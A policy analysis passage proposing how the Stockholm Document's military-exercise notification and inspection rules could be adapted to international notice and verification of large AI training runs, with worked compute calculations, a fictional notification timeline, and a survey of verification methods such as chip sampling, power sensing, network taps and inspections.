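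Developers often change their plans at short notice. Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. In August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Anthropic had also paused training by early September, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the employees' open letter.

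Release dates can slip by much more. Elon Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024 and then dropped the date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. A late release does not prove that training started late, since problems can arise at the end of training. Grok 4.7 missed its release date in September 2026. A likely reason, given in 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), is that too heavy a penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning had taught the model to give up early on hard tasks.

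Developers publish much less about how far ahead they reserve chips. The preamble to the EU's AI Act assumes that this happens before training, and a frontier run needs too many chips to find in a few days. Data centres take longer to arrange. The fastest frontier site took about four months to build, and one that has to wait for permits, transformers or a grid connection probably takes a year or more.

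### Forty-two days before the start

States could require notice 42 days before a run starts or 42 days before it passes the threshold. The table shows the second option with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first three rows describe a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, the reporting threshold for clusters in the abandoned American rule.

| Cluster | Utilisation | Passes 10^26 FLOP after | Notice due |
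|---|---|---|---|
| American reporting line | 40% | 29 days | 13 days before the start |
| American reporting line | 35% | 33 days | 9 days before the start |
| American reporting line | 15% | 77 days | 35 days after the start |
| Colossus 2 | 40% | 2 days | 40 days before the start |

The lower utilisation figures are realistic. Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training in its study of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A government whose developer used its chips inefficiently could therefore delay giving notice until the run was well under way. It would also have to predict the crossing date, which differs by almost seven weeks between the first and third rows.

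With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP the choice matters less, because the same cluster reaches it in about three days at 40% utilisation. But the rule should work for slow clusters too, so developers should give notice 42 days before the planned start. The rule should also define the start, or a developer could call the first three weeks of training a test. The start could be the first day of any computation that counts towards the model's total.

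Forty-two days' notice would give other governments much more warning than they get now. Epoch AI notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. With notice, a rival government would hear of a 90-day run 132 days before the model was finished. For a run that took only six days on a huge cluster, it would have 48 days, 42 of them before the run started. Advance notice therefore matters more as clusters get faster.

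The cost of giving notice depends on when the developer decides to do the run. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports a rent of $1.25 billion a month for the whole Colossus 1 data centre. Leaving a cluster like that idle for 42 days would cost about $1.7 billion. But the developer could use the chips for smaller jobs or to serve customers in the meantime, and it would lose nothing if it gave notice while it was still preparing the run.

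A developer that decided late on a training run would mainly lose time. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay, the same length as the Stockholm notice period, "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers would therefore want to give notice early, perhaps before they were sure the run would go ahead.

If a host postpones an exercise after giving notice, the Stockholm Document requires only that it brief observers on any changes. Training runs are delayed often enough to need a rule. A later start gives other states more time, so a one-line message should be enough, while an earlier start should require a new 42-day notice period. To stop developers from stockpiling old notices, a notice could lapse if the run has not begun within 90 days of the date first given.

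### A calendar with quarterly updates

On 14 November 2025, one day before the Stockholm deadline for yearly calendars, Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters. If the United States had been preparing a calendar for 2026, it could have listed a run for that model. On 8 April 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, one of them with ten trillion parameters. In September another model, Grok 4.8, was about to finish its main stage of training.

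The public does not know how many of these runs the company had already planned in November, or how many would have been above a notification threshold. But a calendar that listed only Grok 5 would probably have given Beijing a poor idea of the year's training runs. Belfield expected in 2024 that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. The list would then be short and fairly stable, but seven models on one cluster suggest that a single developer can plan more runs than that.

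In November a developer can say which large runs it has budgeted for, roughly how big they will be, where they will probably happen and in which quarter they should start. It usually cannot give the 14-day starting window that the Stockholm calendar required. Even a quarter would have been too narrow for Anthropic's move from November to January. The developer could give the size as a range whose upper end is three times the lower. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs take about eight months to grow that much.

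Quarterly updates would deal with most of these changes. On the 15th of February, May, August and November, each state could send a list of the runs it expected to start in the next twelve months. This would combine the Stockholm calendar's one-year horizon with the frequency of the American plan, which looked only six months ahead. American companies objected to quarterly reports mainly because of the detailed questions that would follow each one. Each update would need only a few lines per run, with no questionnaire to answer.

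A separate 42-day notice for every run would cover runs that start and finish between two updates, which the American plan could have missed. The quarterly list would then mainly give other governments time to plan and show them how a developer's intentions change. If a run's expected size rose in three lists in a row, those governments could ask why before it started.

The Stockholm states also banned exercises of more than 40,000 troops that were missing from the calendar. Copying this rule literally would be too harsh for AI. A developer that thought of a new run in December would have to wait until the year after next, when the largest runs might be five times bigger. Developers would probably respond by listing every run they could imagine, which would make the calendar useless.

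A milder rule would let the largest runs start only if they had appeared in a quarterly list at least 42 days earlier. A developer that decided on a run on 16 February, the day after a list went out, would have to wait for the 15 May list and could not start until 26 June, 130 days after its decision. If it decided on 14 May, it would wait 43 days. Many companies would still find 130 days hard to accept, so states should probably apply this rule only to the few very largest runs.

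### Forecasting data centres instead of runs

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will be 16 times greater in two years. At sixfold growth, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, it will be 36 times greater. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest run two years later would use between 8 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Any government can do this calculation, and a developer could hardly improve on it. Two years ahead, a developer does not know which methods it will use or how much of its compute it will spend on reinforcement learning, and it may not yet have the money for the run.

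A state is more likely to know about its future data centres than its future training runs. Large sites need land, power and construction contracts, and outsiders can compare a forecast with satellite images and building permits. By 15 November each year, a state could forecast which large AI data centres are due to open or expand in the year after next. The forecast would give each site's location, owner, power supply, expected capacity in FLOP per second, and the date when each part should start operating.

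Other governments could then estimate the size of the runs that a site would make possible. A site with the capacity of 10 million H100 chips has a peak speed of about 10^22 FLOP per second. In 90 days it could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP at 15% utilisation, or 3.1 × 10^28 at 40%. A site of that size is plausible, since Belfield describes a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power.

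A forecast of capacity would not show who would use it. Constantin reports that SpaceX built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models but rented it to Anthropic after running into delays in the connections to its other data centres and problems with mismatched chips. Colossus 2 is training Grok 5 and also serves Anthropic, under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Developers can also link several sites for one run, as Epoch AI says they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, so the size of the largest site does not limit the size of the largest run.

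The forecast would also miss sites that a company planned and built in a few months. A ban on training at sites missing from the forecast, like Stockholm's ban on the largest unforecast exercises, could keep a finished data centre from being used for training for more than a year. A year's use is worth $15 billion at the rent of Colossus 1. The owner could serve customers from the site in the meantime, but it would press its government hard for an exception. It seems better to require the forecast without imposing a ban, and to require prompt notice of any site that the last forecast left out.

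### What a notice would contain

The 42-day notice can follow the form in paragraphs 34 to 37 of the CSCE text quite closely. The last column gives an estimate of how much each answer would help a commercial competitor.

| Stockholm field | Entry for a training run | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the exercise (34.1) | A neutral code name | No |
| General purpose (34.2) | General or specialised model; commercial, scientific or military; for release or internal use | Partly: product plans |
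| States involved (34.3) | Countries of the developer, the owner of the chips and the site | No |
| Level of command (34.4) | The body that controls the run, and the owner of the chips | Partly: rental contracts |
| Start and end dates (34.5) | The same | Yes: hints at the release date |
| Number of troops (35.1.1) | Total FLOP to two significant figures, and how the developer calculated it | Yes: budget and ambition |
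| Divisions, tanks, guns and helicopters (35.1.2–35.1.5) | Number and type of chips, and their combined peak speed | Partly |
| Aircraft sorties and their purpose (35.1.6–35.1.7) | Large supporting jobs on other chips, such as generating training data | Yes: methods |
| Area, with co-ordinates (36.1) | Location of every site | Seldom: large sites are visible |
| Dates, place and purpose of each phase (36.2–36.3) | Dates and FLOP for pre-training, reinforcement learning and any other stage | Yes: methods |
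| Changes from the calendar (37.1) | Changes from the last quarterly list | No |
| Links to other notifiable activities (37.2) | Earlier models whose weights the run starts from, and related runs | Yes: methods |

A recipient can check the entries for size, dates and chips against each other by dividing the total FLOP by the chips' combined peak speed and the length of the run in seconds, which gives the utilisation. About 30% is normal. A figure of 5% suggests that the developer has understated the run or overstated its chips, and 90% suggests that it has overstated the run or understated its chips. A developer could still pass the check with false entries, but it would have to falsify several of them consistently.

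The form has no entry for the number of parameters, the training data or the model's design. Engineers at a rival company would like to know these, but a foreign ministry does not need them to judge the scale of a run. A rival could not work out the number of parameters from the total compute alone.

Some developers already publish facts that the table marks as secret. Amodei gave the month in which Anthropic's next pre-training run would start, and Musk announced the parameter counts of models that were still in training. But both chose when to disclose these facts, and neither gave the total compute. If states cannot agree on the whole form, they could begin with the code name, the countries, the location, the start date and the size to the nearest power of ten. They could most easily drop the entries for phases, supporting jobs and earlier models, but a notice without them would reveal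 little about runs that mostly improve an existing model.

### Which government gives notice

The Stockholm Document requires notice from both the host state and any other state with a large enough contingent. This rule suits AI because developers often train on other companies' machines, sometimes in other countries.

The host of a training run is the state where the chips are. The developer's home state is where its parent company has its headquarters. Using the parent's headquarters covers subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which the draft American rule apparently left out. The table shows how the rule would apply to some invented cases.

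| Developer | Site | Who gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| American | United States | United States |
| Chinese | Malaysia, a member of the agreement | Malaysia and China |
| Chinese | Malaysia, not a member | China |
| American | United States and Japan, both members | United States and Japan |

In the third case, the run would go unannounced if the home state had no duty to announce it. This duty matters more for AI than it did in Stockholm, where the thirty-five members included almost every state in Europe. An agreement on AI might begin with just the United States and China, whose companies rent chips all over the world.

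In the last case, both hosts should report the size of the whole run, even if the part in Japan is below the threshold. Otherwise, developers could avoid the notice requirement by spreading a run over enough countries. A shared code name would show other states that the two notices describe the same run.

Where two governments report the same run, others can compare their figures. Malaysia would get its information from the owner of the data centre and China from the developer. If Malaysia reported 200,000 chips and China reported 50,000, at least one of them would have to explain the difference. The comparison is less useful if the host government simply copies the developer's figures.

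A host may also know very little about a run, because the owner of a data centre can count the chips that a customer rents but may not know whether the customer is training a model or serving users. The host could therefore forbid owners by law to rent out more than a set capacity until the customer declares in writing whether it plans a notifiable run. The Biden administration's draft rule for American cloud companies would have gathered similar information about foreign customers.

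Paragraph 40 of the Stockholm Document let a host delegate some of its duties towards observers to another state taking part in the exercise. A small country with one foreign-owned data centre might want to delegate the notice in the same way, because the developer's home state would know more about the run. The small country should still confirm the location and the number of chips itself, or there would be nothing to compare with the home state's notice.

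### Unplanned and extended runs

An AI agreement can leave out the Stockholm exception for exercises called without warning to the troops, because early notice does not defeat the purpose of a training run. A developer might urgently need to retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw, but such repairs would normally use far less compute than the threshold. If a repair did exceed the threshold, the state could give notice at once and explain the urgency, and other states could ask for evidence afterwards.

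A run that fails and resumes from a saved copy of the model is still the same run. If the developer discards the weights and starts again, it should send a message with the new dates, but it should not have to wait another 42 days as long as the size and purpose stay the same.

Extensions are more difficult. A developer may train for longer because the model is still improving, and Epoch AI thinks developers can also add newly delivered chips during a run with some engineering work. If a developer had to wait for states' approval or a new notice before each change, expensive clusters would stand idle. But if changes were unrestricted, a developer could announce a run just above the threshold and then make it ten times larger.

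Two limits would cover most cases. A state would have to tell the other states within seven days if a run's expected total compute rose more than 30%, the EU's margin of error, above the announced figure. A run could not pass twice its announced size until 42 days after a new notice.

For example, a developer might announce a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, then decide on day 60 to continue to 8 × 10^26. At the same speed, the run will pass twice the announced figure, 6 × 10^26, on day 180, so the new notice is due by day 138. If the developer also doubles its chips on day 60, the run will pass that figure on day 120 and the notice is due by day 78. In both cases the developer can keep training without a break.

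The same approach works for a run that a developer honestly expected to stay below the threshold. The state should give notice within seven days of the change in forecast. A developer that made this mistake repeatedly would look either careless or dishonest. Developers would have to keep their original estimates, and other governments could ask for them to judge which it was.

### One run from forecast to completion

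In this fictional example, the United States, China and Canada have an agreement like the one described above, with a threshold of 10^28 FLOP for 2029. Alder, an American developer, plans to train a model at a Canadian company's new data centre in Alberta, with the computing capacity of 10 million H100 chips.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | Canada forecasts that the site will open in mid-2029 |
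| 15 November 2028 | Canada and the United States list a run of 1.5–4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, starting between July and September 2029 |
| 15 February and 15 May 2029 | Both states update their lists and narrow the size to about 3 × 10^28 |
| 24 July | Both send the full notice, 42 days before the planned start on 4 September |
| 21 August | Alder needs two more weeks to improve its security, and both states report the new date |
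| 18 September | Pre-training begins |
| 21 October | The run passes 10^28 FLOP |
| 7 December | Pre-training ends and reinforcement learning begins |
| 5 January 2030 | Alder decides to extend reinforcement learning by 90 days |
| 12 January | Last day for both states to report the extension |
| 16 April | The run ends |
| 30 April | Both states report the final total |

In the notice of 24 July, Canada and the United States might write:

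> Run A-29 will train a commercial, general-purpose model for release. Alder will operate the run at one site in Alberta (co-ordinates attached), using chips that belong to the site's Canadian owner. The run will last from 4 September 2029 to 2 January 2030 and use 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP, calculated from hardware. The chips are equivalent to 10 million H100s and have a combined peak speed of 10^22 FLOP per second. Pre-training will take 80 days and use 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, followed by 40 days of reinforcement learning using 5 × 10^27 FLOP. No supporting jobs are above the threshold, and nothing has changed since the last list. The run starts from new weights, not from an earlier model.

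Chinese officials can check that the figures are consistent. At peak speed, the site could perform about 1.04 × 10^29 FLOP in 120 days, and the run would use 28% of that. This is a plausible average if pre-training runs at 35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 15%.

The delay in August requires only a short message. The extension in January raises the expected total to 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP, 40% above the figure in the notice, so the two states have seven days to report it. The new total is still less than twice the announced figure, so Alder can continue without a new notice.

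The report of 30 April has no counterpart in the Stockholm Document, which did not require a host to confirm afterwards how many troops had taken part. Such a report would be useful for AI because the following year's threshold might depend on the size of the largest run. If Alder releases the model in mid-June 2030, Beijing will have known about the data centre for 31 months and about the run for 19.

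## Observing and inspecting a declared training run

To check a notice of a training run, a foreign government would need measurements and records as well as visits. An observer at a military exercise could count tanks through binoculars, but the cabinets in a data centre look the same whatever their chips are computing. No agreement between states yet applies the methods below to AI, and researchers have built and tested only some of them.

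### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier, the government or body doing the checking, must confirm both that declared computing was as described and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. Undeclared computing could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one, and each calls for a different search. A weakness in any of these checks limits the whole system. Erben and colleagues also separate declared from undeclared runs in their advice to the EU.

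Drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers;
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signs;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each layer could in principle be enough for verification on its own, so using several would give the verifier a backup if one failed. States could fairly soon use the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress.

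Twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere released *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Visiting inspectors would presumably count as oversight, repeated calculations as proof, and devices installed in data centres as infrastructure. The paper also examines how governments can turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. A notice on the Stockholm model already contains such claims, because it gives the number of chips, the total compute in FLOP and two dates.

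### Checking a declared run

Take the earlier example of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips over 90 days. The verifier can begin with the hardware. If each server holds eight chips, the site has 12,500 servers, too many to open one by one. Inspectors could choose some at random and compare the chips inside with the list in the declaration. The chance of finding at least one false entry is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

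Here *p* is the share of entries that are false and *k* is the number checked. If 1% of the servers differ from the list, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The result hardly depends on the total number of servers, so a site ten times larger would need about as many checks.

Power use shows how hard the chips worked. Koopmanschap and Barten put the demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), so this site should draw about 100 MW, or 216 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. Sensors would measure the actual figure, and the verifier would add up the energy the declared work should have needed. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. A large gap between the two totals would mean the chips had also done undeclared work.

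Such estimates will never be exact. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test project that aims to infer computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. For the example run, a 10% error is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, safely below a notification threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, as suggested earlier, a 10% error at the site of that run would equal the threshold, which is barely tolerable because any larger error could hide a notifiable run.

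Network taps would provide a record of what the chips received and sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It calculates a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data for a confidential check. By the formula above, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing false records even if only one in a thousand were false.

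These records are most useful at a site that claims to be serving customers, since the answers it sends out should account for most of the chips' work. They are less useful for following a training run, which sends little data out of the site until it ends. To follow one, the verifier would need taps between the servers or chips inside the cluster. According to Baker and colleagues, the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

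The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model), trains the earlier one with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the later one. The two should match except for small, normal differences. Researchers are still working on extra tests to detect code and data designed to pass this check.

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, dividing a 90-day run into 2,160 segments. A verifier with 1,000 chips of the same type would need about 100 hours to repeat one segment. It could repeat 22 segments, or 1% of the run, in about three months, so it could do the checks during the training. If a tenth of the segments were false, 22 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one. At $30,000 a chip, the verifier's cluster would cost $30 million, a hundredth of the price of the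 developer's chips.

A notice does not need all this. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, argues that totals such as a model's training compute are not enough to enforce strict rules on how states build and use AI, such as bans on certain uses of a model or mandatory approval of each model before use. A Stockholm-style notice does not restrict how states build or use AI, and the total is one of the main facts it reports. Chip counts and power meters would probably be enough for most runs, and the verifier could ask for a repetition if the figures were inconsistent.

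### Checking without seeing the model

No developer would hand its checkpoints, code and data to a rival government. Cankaya's working paper would keep them inside the monitored site, in a sealed room for evaluations. The verifier supplies the computers and makes sure they work properly. The developer controls the room and everything that leaves it, which might be a single message on whether the segment matched. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, similarly combines special-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

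The same idea protects the network taps. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light without electronics, gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The developer can recalculate the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else is leaving. With this setup, neither side has to trust a chip the other made.

A second solution uses the AI chips. Some already offer Confidential Computing, a feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data, without showing either party the other's data, and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test an AI model confidentially. Confidential Computing gives the clearest view of what a chip has done, but both governments would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Baker and colleagues cite a report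 by Intel that counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD.

Such methods have drawn some interest in China as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But this is a scholar's opinion about testing models for safety, which falls well short of an offer by Beijing to admit American devices.

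### Looking for undeclared runs

A register of AI chips would be the most systematic way to look for missing ones. It would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. This is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

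Existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the chips with no known owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, but that many in one place would need about as much power as a large city and would be very hard to hide.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider how governments could, within about a year, check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The American export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. The paper is about enforcing American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could help to monitor an international agreement. The checks would not cover chips that China makes for itself, so a register acceptable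 to both countries would need something equivalent for Chinese manufacturers.

Satellites can photograph a data centre without the host state's permission. An AI data centre of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, usually has cooling towers or large water chillers that would be unusual on any other building of that size. In a single study, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

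How much this matters depends on the notification threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks a run stops making economic sense after about nine months, which is slightly less than that. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an undisguised site too small for satellites to recognise is therefore also too small for a notifiable run, unless its owner links it to others.

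Electricity records can narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly level. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine individually, although there are certainly more by now. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have level demand, so a verifier could use the records only to decide where to look. The verifier would also need the co-operation of power companies, which a state with something to hide would probably not allow.

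People who work on a run may report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, not counting most of the people who built and ran the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person. In a system of notice, verifiers could show an engineer the entry for a run and ask whether it matched the work. This would probably work less well for a small military team under close surveillance, and it will become less effective everywhere as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

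### How ready the methods are

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the cost of taps on a site's outer links. The table combines this estimate with the others.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now if the host agrees | Staff and travel |
| Power sensors | In a test project with 16 chips | 18 months for the project |
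| Taps on outer links | Design published | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration device; under 0.01% of the data centre's cost to install |
| Repeating parts of a run | Pilot on one rack of chips | 1% of the run's computing in the example above |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but not secure enough | About $120 billion if 4 million chips had to be replaced |
| Location checks on exported chips | Proposed | About a year |
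| Satellite images | Usable now above 10 MW | No extra cost for states that have satellites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Low |

The pilot on one rack is by the engineering firm Amodo. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how the firm combines network taps with repeated calculations on Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. Lucid wants to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips and any network traffic above agreed limits. The institute's team chooses how to attack the system, without telling Lucid in advance, and will publish the failures too.

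Lucid itself calls the result "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to go from 16 chips to 100,000. Lucid cites Amodo's own assessment that the mathematics of repeated calculation has advanced well, but that work on physical security, proper installation of the taps and the security of the verifier's computers is behind schedule. Cankaya's working paper aims for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1%. No one has met these targets at a frontier data centre.

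Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. Even the highest total, $14.1 million, is less than half the price of the 1,000-chip cluster in the example above.

More money might not be enough if each government develops its verification methods alone. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a group of scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too fast to wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of joint or parallel tests. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) proposes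 that governments start with an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

### Inviting observers

Daley's article examines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would ban any large run that a state has not declared and opened to monitoring. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of chips, and ask for access when the two did not match. Daley does not work out a programme of visits, so the arrangements below adapt those in the Stockholm Document.

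Stockholm's observers could stay for as long as the exercise was above the threshold, but a training run may last for months, with little to watch on most days. Sensors could stay in place throughout, with observers visiting three times:

| Visit | What the observers do |
|---|---|
| Shortly before the start | Check a random sample of chips against the notice, and test the power sensors |
| When pre-training ends | Compare the energy used so far with the notice, and choose segments for the verifier to repeat |
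| After the run | Compare the final total with the notice, and attend tests of the finished model |

Four observers from each state would be better than Stockholm's two, because the work needs knowledge of chips, electricity and machine learning, and probably an interpreter. Only the largest runs would require observers. If the threshold were a third of the size of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that about six to eight models a year would meet it, roughly half the number of exercises that had observers in 1987.

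The tests in the last row go beyond the Stockholm Document, under which nobody measured how well the troops could fight. But other governments would learn from them what the model can do, which the notice leaves out. The observers could bring their own questions on, say, hacking, and run them in the sealed room. The two governments would agree beforehand whether the observers took home a score or only a pass or fail.

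Outside evaluators, including those Amodei wants inside American laboratories, could do much of this work. But Beijing would probably more readily accept evaluators from third countries, or mixed teams in which each side chose half the members.

Even companies in the same country find it difficult to let competitors inspect their models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already on sale, so the tests would have revealed much less than letting a rival inspect a training run in progress.

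Older treaties offer several models for choosing inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47% of cases, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore begin with mutual visits, while one with more members might need an international organisation to carry out inspections.

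The organisation would not have to be enormous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. The upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 MW in 2023 was also about 1,300. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 100 inspectors. Pay may be a bigger problem than staff numbers, since these inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior engineer at an AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

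### Inspecting on demand

The Stockholm Document's 36-hour deadline for admitting inspectors is less than 2% of a 90-day training run but a quarter of a six-day one. The chips will still be there when the inspectors arrive, since a data centre cannot disperse as an army division can, but there will be no trace of what they were computing unless it was recorded. The host should therefore have to preserve all power, network and rental records from the moment it receives an inspection request.

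A team of four, as in Stockholm, would have 48 hours. Working separately and spending ten minutes on each server, they could check 300 servers in about twelve and a half hours. They could also read the meters, interview staff and compare rental contracts with the declarations. The pattern of power use may show whether the chips are training a model or serving users, though Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse to settle the matter alone. Repeating a single hour of training would take the 1,000-chip cluster about four days, so the result would come after the team had left.

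Restricted areas are a bigger problem than they were in 1986. A Stockholm inspector who could not enter a barracks could still see whether a division was in the field. If a host closes a data centre because the armed forces use it, inspectors see nothing that matters. One answer, based on the rule that states could not close whole training grounds, is to let the host cover screens, lock up documents and close individual rooms, but not exclude inspectors from an entire site that draws more than 10 MW for computing.

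Inspectors can learn a lot without going inside a facility. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The network tap on a data centre's outer cables similarly records what crosses the boundary. A government might accept such a device even if it would never admit foreigners to a military computing hall.

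Governments may also hesitate to ask for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have tended not to use their right to challenge a suspected violator backed by a great power. They suggest that unexplained computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A large, steady power demand at an unregistered site could be one trigger. After 1990, the European states avoided the problem more simply by making inspections routine.

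Some inspections will end without a clear answer, because a fingerprint mismatch can result from deliberate deception, a faulty chip or a mistake in the verifier's software. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take in turn: ask for an explanation, investigate the mismatch, demand closer monitoring, ask for the cluster to be paused, and impose a partial penalty. Cankaya's working paper adds that the two sides should agree on the procedure beforehand and test the equipment long enough to learn which false alarms are common.

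### Three inspections or seven

The Stockholm quota would need changing for an agreement between two countries, because it allows only one inspection a year from the same state. The United States could therefore inspect China only once a year. The two countries would have to negotiate a new number, and a well-known earlier negotiation of this kind went wrong.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with and how much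 spying it would risk to reduce it.

A simple calculation shows why science could not have settled the number of inspections. Suppose satellites find ten suspicious sites in a year, one of which is hiding a large training run, and inspectors choose among them at random. They have a 30% chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 70% chance with seven. Cankaya's working paper uses a standard rule from computer security, that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. By that rule, the loss would have to be more than 3.3 times the value of the hidden run with three inspections, and more than 1.4 times with seven.

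Engineers can improve the first figure in that rule by reducing false alarms or choosing sites better. They cannot say how much Beijing would value a secret lead in AI, or how much it would mind the scandal. American officials who thought a single hidden run could decide the contest permanently would consider even seven inspections too few, while officials who thought it would give China a few months' advantage might accept three.

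The test ban treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. Washington and Beijing could similarly limit their agreement to the training runs they declare. They would accept meters and visits for those runs and use their own satellites and spies to look for undeclared ones.

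## Secrecy, rivalry and the effect of declarations

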